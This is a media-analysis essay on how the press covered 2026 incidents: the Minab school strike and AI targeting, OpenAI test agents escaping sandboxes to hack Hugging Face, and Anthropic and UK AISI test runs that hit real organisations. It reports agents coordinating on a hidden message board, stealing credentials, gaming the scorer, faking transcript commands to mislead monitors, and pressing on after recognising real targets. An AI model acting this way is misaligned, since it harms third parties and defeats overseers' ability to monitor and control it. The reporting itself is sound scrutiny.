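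Reporters asked Hegseth's office whether AI had played a part in the school strike. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the office referred them to Centcom, which declined to comment during the investigation. That is normal, but it left the question unanswered for months. Anthropic could not have answered it either, because it cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models.

In the second week of March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how far the military had used AI in the Iran strikes and whether the Pentagon would investigate the school attack as a war crime. The letter gave news organisations a good reason to repeat these questions, but it was not itself evidence.

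Few of the reports that linked AI to the strike said AI had caused it. The boldest early claim came from This Week in Worcester, a local news site, which reported on 6 March that an AI program had flagged the school's position from old, archived intelligence. AI Productivity's *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing* repeated this claim. It warned readers that details were limited, but its headline made the Pentagon's inquiry sound like an inquiry into AI. An unnamed official described a much broader investigation to NPR, with interviews of everyone from the planners to the people who carried out the strike. AI Productivity also wrote of "an AI-powered targeting system", a description that fits the military's Maven software better than Claude.

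Other outlets raised the possibility without asserting it. Newswav put it in a headline as a question, *Old intelligence and AI?* A question contains no claim for an editor to correct, but readers may still come away with the suspicion. On 24 March the trade publication Military Times ran *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The phrase "casts shadow over" connects the two subjects but leaves the connection unclear. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* was more precise, attributing to critics the claim that relying too much on AI had led to targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths.

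The technology site The Decoder ran a headline that is easy to misread. It begins *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* and goes on to say that the military missed a note identifying one of them as a school. Grammatically, the military missed the note, but many readers will have assumed that the AI did.

### What Maven does, and where the targets come from

The main American targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines information from radar, satellites, drones and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can also identify the unit best placed to strike a target, and propose a direction of attack and a weapon. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described these functions at a Palantir conference on 12 March, according to the Arms Control Association.

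In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) wrote that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them. An officer plans a strike by clicking and dragging items on a screen, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

A language model such as Claude has a smaller role in this system. It scans documents quickly and summarises the relevant ones. A bad summary could mislead an officer and get people killed, but summarising a file on a building is different from deciding to bomb it. Albergotti wrote that language models were not yet capable of making targeting decisions.

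Maven also uses computer vision to identify objects in images. Air Force Times reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. These are old Pentagon figures, which Bloomberg published in 2024. They also have little to do with Minab, because the sky was clear, the building had stood in the same place for years, and the mistake was about what people used it for.

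The military usually selects a fixed site like this one long before a war and calls it a deliberate target, as opposed to one that appears or moves during the fighting. Centcom keeps a list of targets in Iran that the United States has compiled over decades, and military lawyers review it. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs the databases of foreign sites used for such lists, including an older system, MIDB, and its replacement, MARS, which is behind schedule. Staff called target developers use the intelligence to prepare a file on each site.

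The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected places. When a barracks becomes a school, somebody has to correct its database entry and add it to a no-strike list. If nobody does either, everyone who later uses the records sees a military building, and a language model that summarised the entry accurately would repeat the mistake.

### The corrections

Albergotti published his article on 18 March, citing former military officials and people familiar with "aspects of" the bombing campaign. These sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. They said that analysts had missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database, and that officials had overlooked changes visible from above, such as new walls and a separate entrance.

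Most of the article describes how the military normally chooses targets, so its wording about this strike is tentative. The compound "would have been" a deliberate target and was "likely" on the Centcom list. In the last day or two before the strike, reviewers would have checked the target again and could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, but Albergotti wrote that it was unclear whether anybody had asked. He had good grounds for saying that human error was the probable cause, but he could not rule out a contribution from AI because he had no account of how the Minab file passed through the system.

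He also argued that AI would probably not have made this error, because an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings, and Stewart and Ali mention archived copies of the school's own website. An AI told to search the web for every target might well have found the school, but nobody is known to have used such a tool. If an AI had been told only to summarise the targeting database, it would have described the site as a naval base.

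The next day, Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) repeated the correction more cautiously than the original. Newser put "Report:" in front of its headline and wrote that critics "may have been" too quick to blame AI. The Washington Post's reporting also pointed to the target list. Kevin Baker, writing in The Guardian on 26 March, blamed an outdated database entry and years of human choices. Baker's account is more defensible than Semafor's headline because "human choices" can include decisions about buying targeting software and how fast to use it.

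Later reporting strongly supported the part of the correction about old records. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike. Agencies did not share this finding widely enough, and the target developers did not know about it. Reuters' sources also said the people preparing the target files appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. These sources were all anonymous and could be the same few people, but their account fits the building's history.

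Press accounts still conflicted after the correction. In November, O'Connor called the school strike an "AI-linked miscalculation" in an article published under a headline about AI having "betrayed" the war. Former officials said in the same article that the AI systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do, and that people may have been unable to keep up. O'Connor also wrote that media reports citing US officials had attributed the strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and "an over-reliance on AI". Over-reliance is a human error, but if those officials are right, Semafor's "not AI" was still wrong.

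### The official investigations

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but not published the result. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial review had found that US forces were likely responsible, and a formal investigation followed within a week. Centcom received its findings in April, according to Egypt Independent. In July more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified version, and a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was "ongoing". By comparison, after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

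The only official findings published so far come from independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council to investigate abuses in Iran. Their 17 September report covers two American strikes that killed at least 178 civilians, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Korea Times. Twenty-two of them died in Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 deaths in Minab.

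The experts concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact". YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that two munitions hit the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved. The two hits are strong evidence against the explanation that a missile aimed at the base next door missed, and they fit the theory that somebody had listed the school building itself as a target.

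The experts also found that the failure to update and verify the intelligence went beyond negligence. They believe the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. They had asked the US government in June for information and meetings and received no answer, so they presumably reached this view without the American targeting files. The Associated Press story does not mention AI.

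Headlines about the report varied in accuracy. The experts found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime, a lower standard than proof in a criminal court. The Associated Press used the word "possible" in its headline. YAC News, an activist site, left out any such qualification, as did Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), which carried a Reuters story.

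Reuters reported that, according to the UN report, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The Associated Press story doesn't mention this. Intelligence about a person's location soon goes out of date, and Albergotti wrote that the military mostly uses AI to find such time-sensitive targets. If the claim is right, the military didn't choose the school only because it was on an old list, and Semafor's reason for thinking AI had little to do with the strike is weaker. But the claim is hard to reconcile with what officials told the Associated Press, and it should not carry much weight unless the American files confirm it.

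### Does speed shift the blame?

The phrase "humans, not AI" combines the claim that people let a record go out of date with the claim that AI made no difference. There is good evidence that the record was out of date, but that evidence doesn't show whether AI made anyone less likely to notice the mistake in time.

AI could have had that effect by increasing the number of targets. According to O'Connor's figures, the American and Israeli campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's total works out at one target every 86 seconds, more than twice the month's average rate.

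Suppose 50 reviewers each have 16 working hours for the final check. They can spend four hours on each target if there are 200, but only 48 minutes if there are 1,000. The numbers of reviewers and hours are invented, but they show how faster planning can leave less time to check each target, even if every person and program works as well as before. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators now have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review each target, and that mistakes would follow.

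The number of people checking also mattered, and the Trump administration had reduced it. Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm went from ten people to one, according to Newswav. Hegseth also shrank a Pentagon office that had been updating the no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that the staff knew the list was out of date.

There are good reasons to doubt that speed explains this strike. The school was hit on the first day of a war that planners had prepared for, and if it was a deliberate target, the military had years to check it. Even 48 minutes would have been enough to compare two satellite photographs or find the school's website. The United States also made similar mistakes before it had these tools. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed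 at least 42 people, and the 2021 Kabul strike. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, with no AI involved.

These precedents show that people can make such errors without AI, but not that AI leaves the number of errors unchanged. Larry Lewis, who advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error". Even if the share of wrong entries stayed the same, the military would then kill more people by mistake in a given period, because it would work through the entries faster. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Pentagon programme that Maven is named after, warned in Semafor's own article against relying too much on machine outputs and "short-circuiting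 critical human review".

AI could also help check targets. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software that compares every target with public services such as Google Maps and flags discrepancies for a person to examine. Such a check might have saved the school. Lewis said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them.

If speed did contribute, most of the responsibility still lies with people, but with a wider group of them. The outdated record alone points to an analyst whose discovery went nowhere and the staff who maintained the database, while including speed adds the commanders who set the pace, the officials who cut the number of checkers and the people who designed and bought the software. "Humans, not AI" is therefore too narrow as well as too confident, because it encourages readers to look for a careless analyst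 and ignore decisions made much higher up.

None of this makes it likely that Claude was to blame. On the known facts, Claude may at most have summarised documents about the compound, and nobody has shown that it did. The Pentagon should be able to find out whether Maven recommended the building or only displayed an existing entry, how long the last reviewer spent on it, and whether anyone asked for newer images. As of 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

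## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies published long technical accounts, whereas the Pentagon has not released its findings about Minab. Outside researchers also studied more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts. News outlets got the main event right as soon as OpenAI admitted it, but they made several mistakes about the details, and some of the more reassuring accounts also turned out to be wrong.

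### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, a model has to attack software with a known flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, to prove that it got in. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes without direct internet access. It had also reduced the models' safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide how well the models could hack. Some of the tasks may have no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

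Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They found flaws in a service that supplied the sandboxes with software, and used the service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. On 9 July an agent took control of an application running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and agents later used the application as a base. The next day another agent collected Hugging Face users' login credentials that were already exposed online. From 11 to 13 July agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, stole more credentials and copied some private data. Some outlets therefore date the attack from 9 July and others from 11 July, and both dates are defensible.

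The public learned all this in stages.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | What outsiders could not yet know |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an intrusion by an autonomous agent system | Who ran the agents, and on which model |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models did it during a test | When OpenAI noticed, and how many agents took part |
| 25 July | A Reuters story based on unnamed sources describes OpenAI's delay | Whether the sources were right |
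| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a dated forensic timeline | What had gone wrong inside OpenAI before 9 July |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the agents' message board at Black Hat, a security conference | Which warnings OpenAI's staff had seen |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish full reports | What an outside check of OpenAI's own response would find |

### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI

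Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed the intrusion on "an autonomous AI agent system" and said the company did not know which model powered it. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safety training somebody had bypassed or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. Both suggestions were wrong, but the company had made clear that it was guessing.

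Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, attributed to Hugging Face the claim that an agent had run the whole attack. The attribution was sensible because the company could see what the agents did on its own servers but not whether a person was giving them orders from somewhere else. OpenAI worked out its role that same day and announced on 21 July that "a combination of OpenAI models" had carried out the attack while taking a test (OpenAI, 2026).

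Several headlines then attributed the words "secretly", "rogue" or "accidentally" to OpenAI, although its post contains none of them. *Fortune* ran *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle ran *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), and NPR, the American public radio network, ran *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. A *Fortune* newsletter by Nusca (2026) put "Our models accidentally compromised Hugging Face" after the company's name and a colon, as if quoting it.

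Whether "rogue" is fair is a separate argument. "Secretly" is the most specific of the three words because it means the models concealed what they were doing, and the post gave no evidence of that. The evidence that emerged in August is mixed. Many agents tried to hide their cheating from the program that would score them. But according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the researchers who read the transcripts, they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

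OpenAI's wording was also misleading about when it discovered the attack. After describing the attack on Hugging Face, the post said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader could easily have taken this to mean that OpenAI noticed the attack while it was happening. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly. Reporters could not have known this on 21 July, but the post gave no date for the discovery, and they could have asked for one.

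### What Reuters learned from unnamed sources

Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not recognise its own agent's work until after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. OpenAI staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and the two companies first discussed the attack on about 20 July. By then Hugging Face had called the FBI. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, confirmed some of the dates on the record, but most of what Reuters reported about OpenAI came from unnamed sources. OpenAI said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked what they were.

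The August reports support Reuters on the main point. OpenAI's technical report says the company began investigating after the alert of 19 July and found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. On 20 July, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face asking it to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because the intruder had taken them. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) called this his favourite detail of the affair.

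Reuters seems to have been wrong about when the companies first spoke. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data, not realising that its own agents were responsible. The spokeswoman may have had this in mind when she complained of inaccuracies. If so, she probably didn't elaborate because the details would have embarrassed OpenAI.

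More seriously, the story made OpenAI look better than it should have. Reuters counted at least a week between the first troubling behaviour, on about 9 July, and when OpenAI understood it. In August OpenAI disclosed that one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Counting from late May, the delay was nearly eight weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) rightly led with these missed warnings.

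Three of Reuters' sources also described notes on how to get around OpenAI's restrictions, which an agent had left "apparently for future versions of itself". The notes existed, but this description was incomplete. OpenAI says that such notes usually began as an agent's own memory aid, and that other agents then found them and started to reply. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the July attack. OpenAI's report suggests that they were, because the agents that set up the July message board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier board was in use.

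One of the sources said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and this is still unexplained. OpenAI says its monitors did not run on the July evaluations, but leaving monitors off is different from an agent disconnecting them.

Fox Business introduced a new mistake when it rewrote a Reuters report as *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Reuters had written that OpenAI did not realise its role until *after* 16 July, the date of Hugging Face's post. Fox Business changed this to "It wasn't until July 16", which implies that OpenAI found out that day and kept quiet for five days, a much more serious charge than failing to notice.

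### Was Modal hacked?

Hugging Face reported in its forensic timeline that the agents had used an environment on another provider's infrastructure as a base. Writing for Reuters on 28 July, Seetharaman, Satter and Cai identified the provider as Modal Labs of New York. They wrote in their first sentence that the agent had compromised "a customer at a second tech company", and in their second that Modal's executives said the company itself was not hacked.

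Other outlets blurred the distinction on the same day or the next:

- Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) had an accurate headline, but then called Modal "the second company" that the agents had hacked.
- In *Fortune*, Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, began by saying that the agents "also breached a second technology company".
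- Also in *Fortune*, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, first wrote that Modal said the agent had accessed "its systems". A few paragraphs later she reported that Hugging Face had quietly edited its account to make clear that Modal was not hacked.

All three articles gave the correct version further down, so readers could have spotted the mistake. Getting into one customer's unprotected application is different from getting into Modal's whole platform. Modal said in a statement that the customer's application was designed to run code sent by anyone on the internet, without a password. Modal has a commercial reason to say this, but OpenAI's technical report gives the same account, and OpenAI would have no reason to protect Modal at a customer's expense.

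Specialists made small mistakes here too. Willison wrote in his timeline, based on OpenAI's Black Hat talk, that the application had a weak access key. According to both Modal and OpenAI's later report, it required no authentication.

### Whose benchmark was it?

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) called ExploitGym "an internal benchmark", and Tom's Hardware called it "OpenAI's ExploitGym benchmark". ExploitGym has a published paper and public code, and OpenAI was running its own copy. The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI's announcement used the phrase "an internal evaluation" to describe the testing. But the announcement also linked to the benchmark. Any reporter could have found the paper by 22 July, when Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, put it first in a list of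 three public documents that explained the incident.

The benchmark being public helps explain the attack. If it had been private, the agents would have had no reason to look for its answers on a public website. They also misjudged the test because they had read about it online. According to the paper, the scoring checks both that the flag is correct and that the model got it by exploiting the intended flaw, but OpenAI's copy did not make the second check.

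Greenblatt writes that within four hours, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and passed, but they instead spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that none of this improved the agents' scores.

Nearly every July report said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. OpenAI had said the same, and an expert quoted by NPR compared the attack to a student breaking into a teacher's house for the answer key. The researchers who read the transcripts found that the agents seemed more interested in how the scoring worked than in the answers. OpenAI's August account still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver. The two explanations overlap, and "to cheat on a test" covers both, so reporters who used that phrase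 made a better-supported claim.

### The message board

In a talk at Black Hat on 5 August, OpenAI explained how the agents had communicated. In May an agent needed a file that somebody had accidentally left out of its task, so it left a note in the software service asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, and by late May they were exchanging ways to reach the internet. On 4 July their activity overloaded and crashed the service. OpenAI's engineers removed the agents' access and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the messages. On 8 July agents started a new message board, where they spelled out messages in folder names.

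The reports of the talk made OpenAI sound better informed than it was. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI "discovered its models’ messages and shut down the operation" in early July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) likewise reported that OpenAI cleared the board and believed it had fixed the problem. Three weeks later, OpenAI said the clearing was a side effect of other repairs and that the leaders handling the crash did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered.

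But the staff who investigated the 27 June alert had connected the ExploitGym agents to "an improvised message board" about a week before the crash. So someone at OpenAI knew, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. Much the same seems to have happened to an analyst's discovery about the school in Minab.

### One model, two models or 1,200 agents

News outlets differed on how many models were involved in the breach. On 21 July, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) referred to one model in its headline and "models" in its first sentence. Deutsche Welle's story had the same mismatch. SiliconANGLE and NPR said there were two. OpenAI had described the models involved as "including" GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released that month, and a more capable model. Forlini noticed the word "including" and quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,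 who had told *Fortune*, "we mentioned two of them, but we said it's a combination of different models".

What OpenAI had said justified her caution, although it later emerged that two models had taken part in the Hugging Face intrusion. A third took part only in a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, on 19 July. Greenblatt estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The Axios headline was therefore wrong on the evidence of 21 July but nearly right on the evidence available by the end of August.

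OpenAI also changed its description of the other model. In July it called it "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested that it would be released. A week later OpenAI said that it had never meant to release the model. Axios reported on 28 July that the attack had involved no models planned for upcoming release, but later in the same article still called one of them "a yet-to-be-released model". By late August OpenAI described the model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to be highly persistent. That persistence may explain more about the attack than any difference in general ability.

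Describing the attacker as "one agent" was much less accurate than describing it as "one model". A developer can run the same model as thousands of agents at once, each with its own task and sandbox. Reuters referred throughout to "the agent", which suggested a single escaped program. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

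Using "the agent" in a headline also hides how differently the agents behaved. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, so those on the board were a small minority. Some read the board and left. One wrote in its reasoning (the text a model produces while working on a problem) that the attack was "clearly unethical. We won't." When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another objected. None of this was public in July, when OpenAI had said only that several models were involved. But headline writers could easily have used "the models" or "agents", which would have been safer than "the agent".

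### How much did the missing safeguards matter?

Most July reports mentioned that OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for the test. SiliconANGLE used OpenAI's phrase, "reduced cyber refusals", while Tom's Hardware wrote that the company's safeguards had been removed. Both were fair summaries of the announcement, in which OpenAI said it had reduced the models' refusals and left out the separate programs that block dangerous hacking requests in its products.

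The August reports show that several protections were missing from the test, some for better reasons than others. OpenAI had to remove the refusals and blocking programs, because otherwise the test would have measured those filters rather than the models. It also ran the models without the standing instructions and supporting software they have in ChatGPT. When it later repeated the test with these in place, it found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

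Finally, OpenAI had not switched on the monitors that read a model's reasoning and raise an alarm. The monitors would not have stopped an agent from showing how well it could hack, so there seems to be little reason to leave them off during a hacking test. OpenAI says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favorable, because it applies to the version in use in late August, and by then OpenAI had been improving its monitoring with knowledge of the breach.

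A story that says only "the safety filters were off" is therefore accurate but misleading. Readers may think that the models did what any unfiltered model would do, or that OpenAI was reckless to turn off the filters. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI relied on the sandbox and had nobody watching. OpenAI's 21 July announcement hinted at this by listing better monitoring of internal tests among the things the company needed to improve.

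### Early reassurances

NPR quoted Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who objected to the idea of an AI acting on its own. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said. The August reports support his point and describe other human decisions that he could not have known about, such as the advice on 27 June to let the test continue.

Cools also said that the system had "followed specific instructions based on the prompt". Later evidence undermines this claim. The instructions were to use complex attack paths against a test target. Nobody told the models to attack another company, and at least one agent noted the difference in its reasoning: "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF." That agent paused, but another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued.

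Forlini's article of 29 July had a reassuring subheading, "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task", and she suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating. But if language models can be said to know anything, these agents knew that they were hacking. The transcripts contain lines such as "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and agents did extensive research on how to disguise their cheating. Forlini's evidence was reasonable at the time, since OpenAI had said that the models were only trying to solve the test, and a Hugging Face employee had pointed out that the agent ran its destructive cloud commands in a mode that simulates them.

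OpenAI's engineers thought they had closed the gaps in the agents' containment by 6 July. Testing resumed the next day, but on 8 July agents were on the internet again through a different flaw.

Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University took the other side of the debate, telling NPR that the AI "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell". His remark has held up well, partly because he qualified it. The August reports found no human direction, though the hack involved hundreds of agents rather than a single one.

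### The outside review

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their review on the same day as OpenAI's report. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, who works for Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, as well as the contents of the main message board.

Most surprisingly, the researchers found that the agents cooperated. One agent directed much of the work and sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Others agreed to end their runs early, at the risk of failing, so that the rest could learn how the scoring worked. Agents also developed a way to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such fakes, though all those the researchers saw were small and easy to spot.

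The review is independent in that METR took no payment, and the researchers stand by their conclusions. But OpenAI set its scope and could remove any non-public information. METR also accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000, and relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to go through transcripts too long for three people to read. METR disclosed that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of its wording. Such frankness is rare among investigators and is a good reason to trust the rest of the report, but the admission is also a reason to read its praise of OpenAI with some care.

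Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the groups to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates are close to the official scope, which began on 26 June, and they fit the evidence well, since virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The limit matters because the missed warnings of May and June fell almost entirely outside it. The researchers did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and they did not check its technical report. The evidence that people at OpenAI failed to act therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself. That evidence is fairly strong, because companies rarely invent their own mistakes, but OpenAI also decided how much to disclose. It does not explain why the staff on call in June saw no need to stop the test, and it says it is still reviewing how it handles such warnings.

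### Was it a marketing stunt?

Some people suspected a marketing stunt, because a story about models clever enough to escape containment also promotes those models. The suspicion had some basis, since OpenAI sells AI for cybersecurity and was the only source for much of what the public knew in July.

If the theory means that OpenAI staged the attack, it can be true only if many other people were involved. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, announced it without knowing who was responsible and reported it to law enforcement. Modal confirmed that agents had used its customer's application. The outside researchers read transcripts that show hundreds of agents getting in each other's way, which someone staging an attack would be unlikely to fake.

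The publicity was also bad for OpenAI, which, according to Reuters, was preparing for a possible stock market listing. The story was that the company had lost control of its own software and failed to notice. OpenAI says it then paused some of its training and that its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

A weaker version of the theory, that OpenAI used a real failure to promote its models, is much easier to defend. In its July announcement, OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and the unreleased model "even more capable". It included a chart of how well recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, perform in long cyberattacks, and encouraged security teams to apply for access and "experiment with these models now". Hugging Face also had something to promote. It champions open models, and in its first disclosure it pointed out that commercial models had refused to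 help it analyse the attack, so it had used an open-weight one from China.

Reporters could separate what happened from how impressive the companies said it was. Hugging Face's logs provided evidence of the intrusion from the start, but the only support for the claim that the unreleased model was "even more capable" was OpenAI's own statement.

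## Incidents the press learned of late, August and September 2026

Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion itself and announced it within days. In five other cases from the spring and summer of 2026, most of the people affected noticed nothing unusual, and reporters had nothing to cover until somebody published an account.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester knew | When it became public, and through whom | Event to publication | Knowledge to publication |
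|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's intrusions at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July, Anthropic | 13 to 17 weeks for the earliest | 6 days |
| Agents in UK government tests | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute | 7 to 10 days | 7 days |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | 24 May to 2 July | By August, according to unnamed sources | 4 September, outside researchers and Reuters | Nearly 15 weeks from the start | "Weeks" |
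| OpenAI agents on Australian government sites | June | Mid-August | 23 September, Australia's prime minister | 12 to 16 weeks | About 5½ weeks |
| OpenAI agents on US government sites | Summer, no exact dates published | Not disclosed | 25 September, OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |

When a developer takes a long time to discover an incident, it suggests that nobody was watching the agents. Any long delay after that means somebody chose to wait or could not decide whom to tell.

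### Claude's three intrusions

OpenAI's admission of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at three real organisations. In each run, Claude was supposed to find a hidden string by breaking into a fictional target. The prompt said there was no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, had misunderstood each other.

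In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

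Chan (2026) reported this for *Fortune* with the Associated Press in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. The headline is inaccurate because Claude used a connection that people had left open, and Anthropic says no model deliberately tried to escape. PBS ran the Associated Press story under an accurate headline, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

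Anthropic was too lenient on its models when its summary called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a model acting against its developers' intentions). Fortune (2026) repeated this description. It fits the research model, but Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that uploading the package to the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the calendar showed 2026. A story that mentions only the misconfiguration leaves out what the models did after they had reason to stop.

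*Fortune* also reported that none of the three organisations had detected the intrusions. Anthropic had reached only two of them, so it could not have known whether the third had detected anything, but it made the same mistake in one place in its own post.

Anthropic disclosed the incidents quickly, six days after finding them. But the transcripts of the first attacks had been available for about three months before anyone checked them for break-ins. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told *Fortune* that the prompt disclosure was encouraging but that the apparent lack of live monitoring was a concern.

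### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, disclosed its incident fairly quickly. A security alert went off within three days of its agents starting to misbehave, and AISI published a week later. AISI's *Incident Report* says the alert concerned data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

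The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI published the full prompt, and after reading it, Schneier (2026) concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models "found loopholes in the rules" without breaking any. That is a fair reading of the prompt, but AISI had assumed that models with safety training would not need an instruction against deceiving strangers, and the test showed that this assumption was wrong.

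Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026) reported that "a pair of AI agents" had gone off-script. Two models were involved, but the actions came from agents in ten separate runs. Several outlets had also confused models with agents when they covered Hugging Face.

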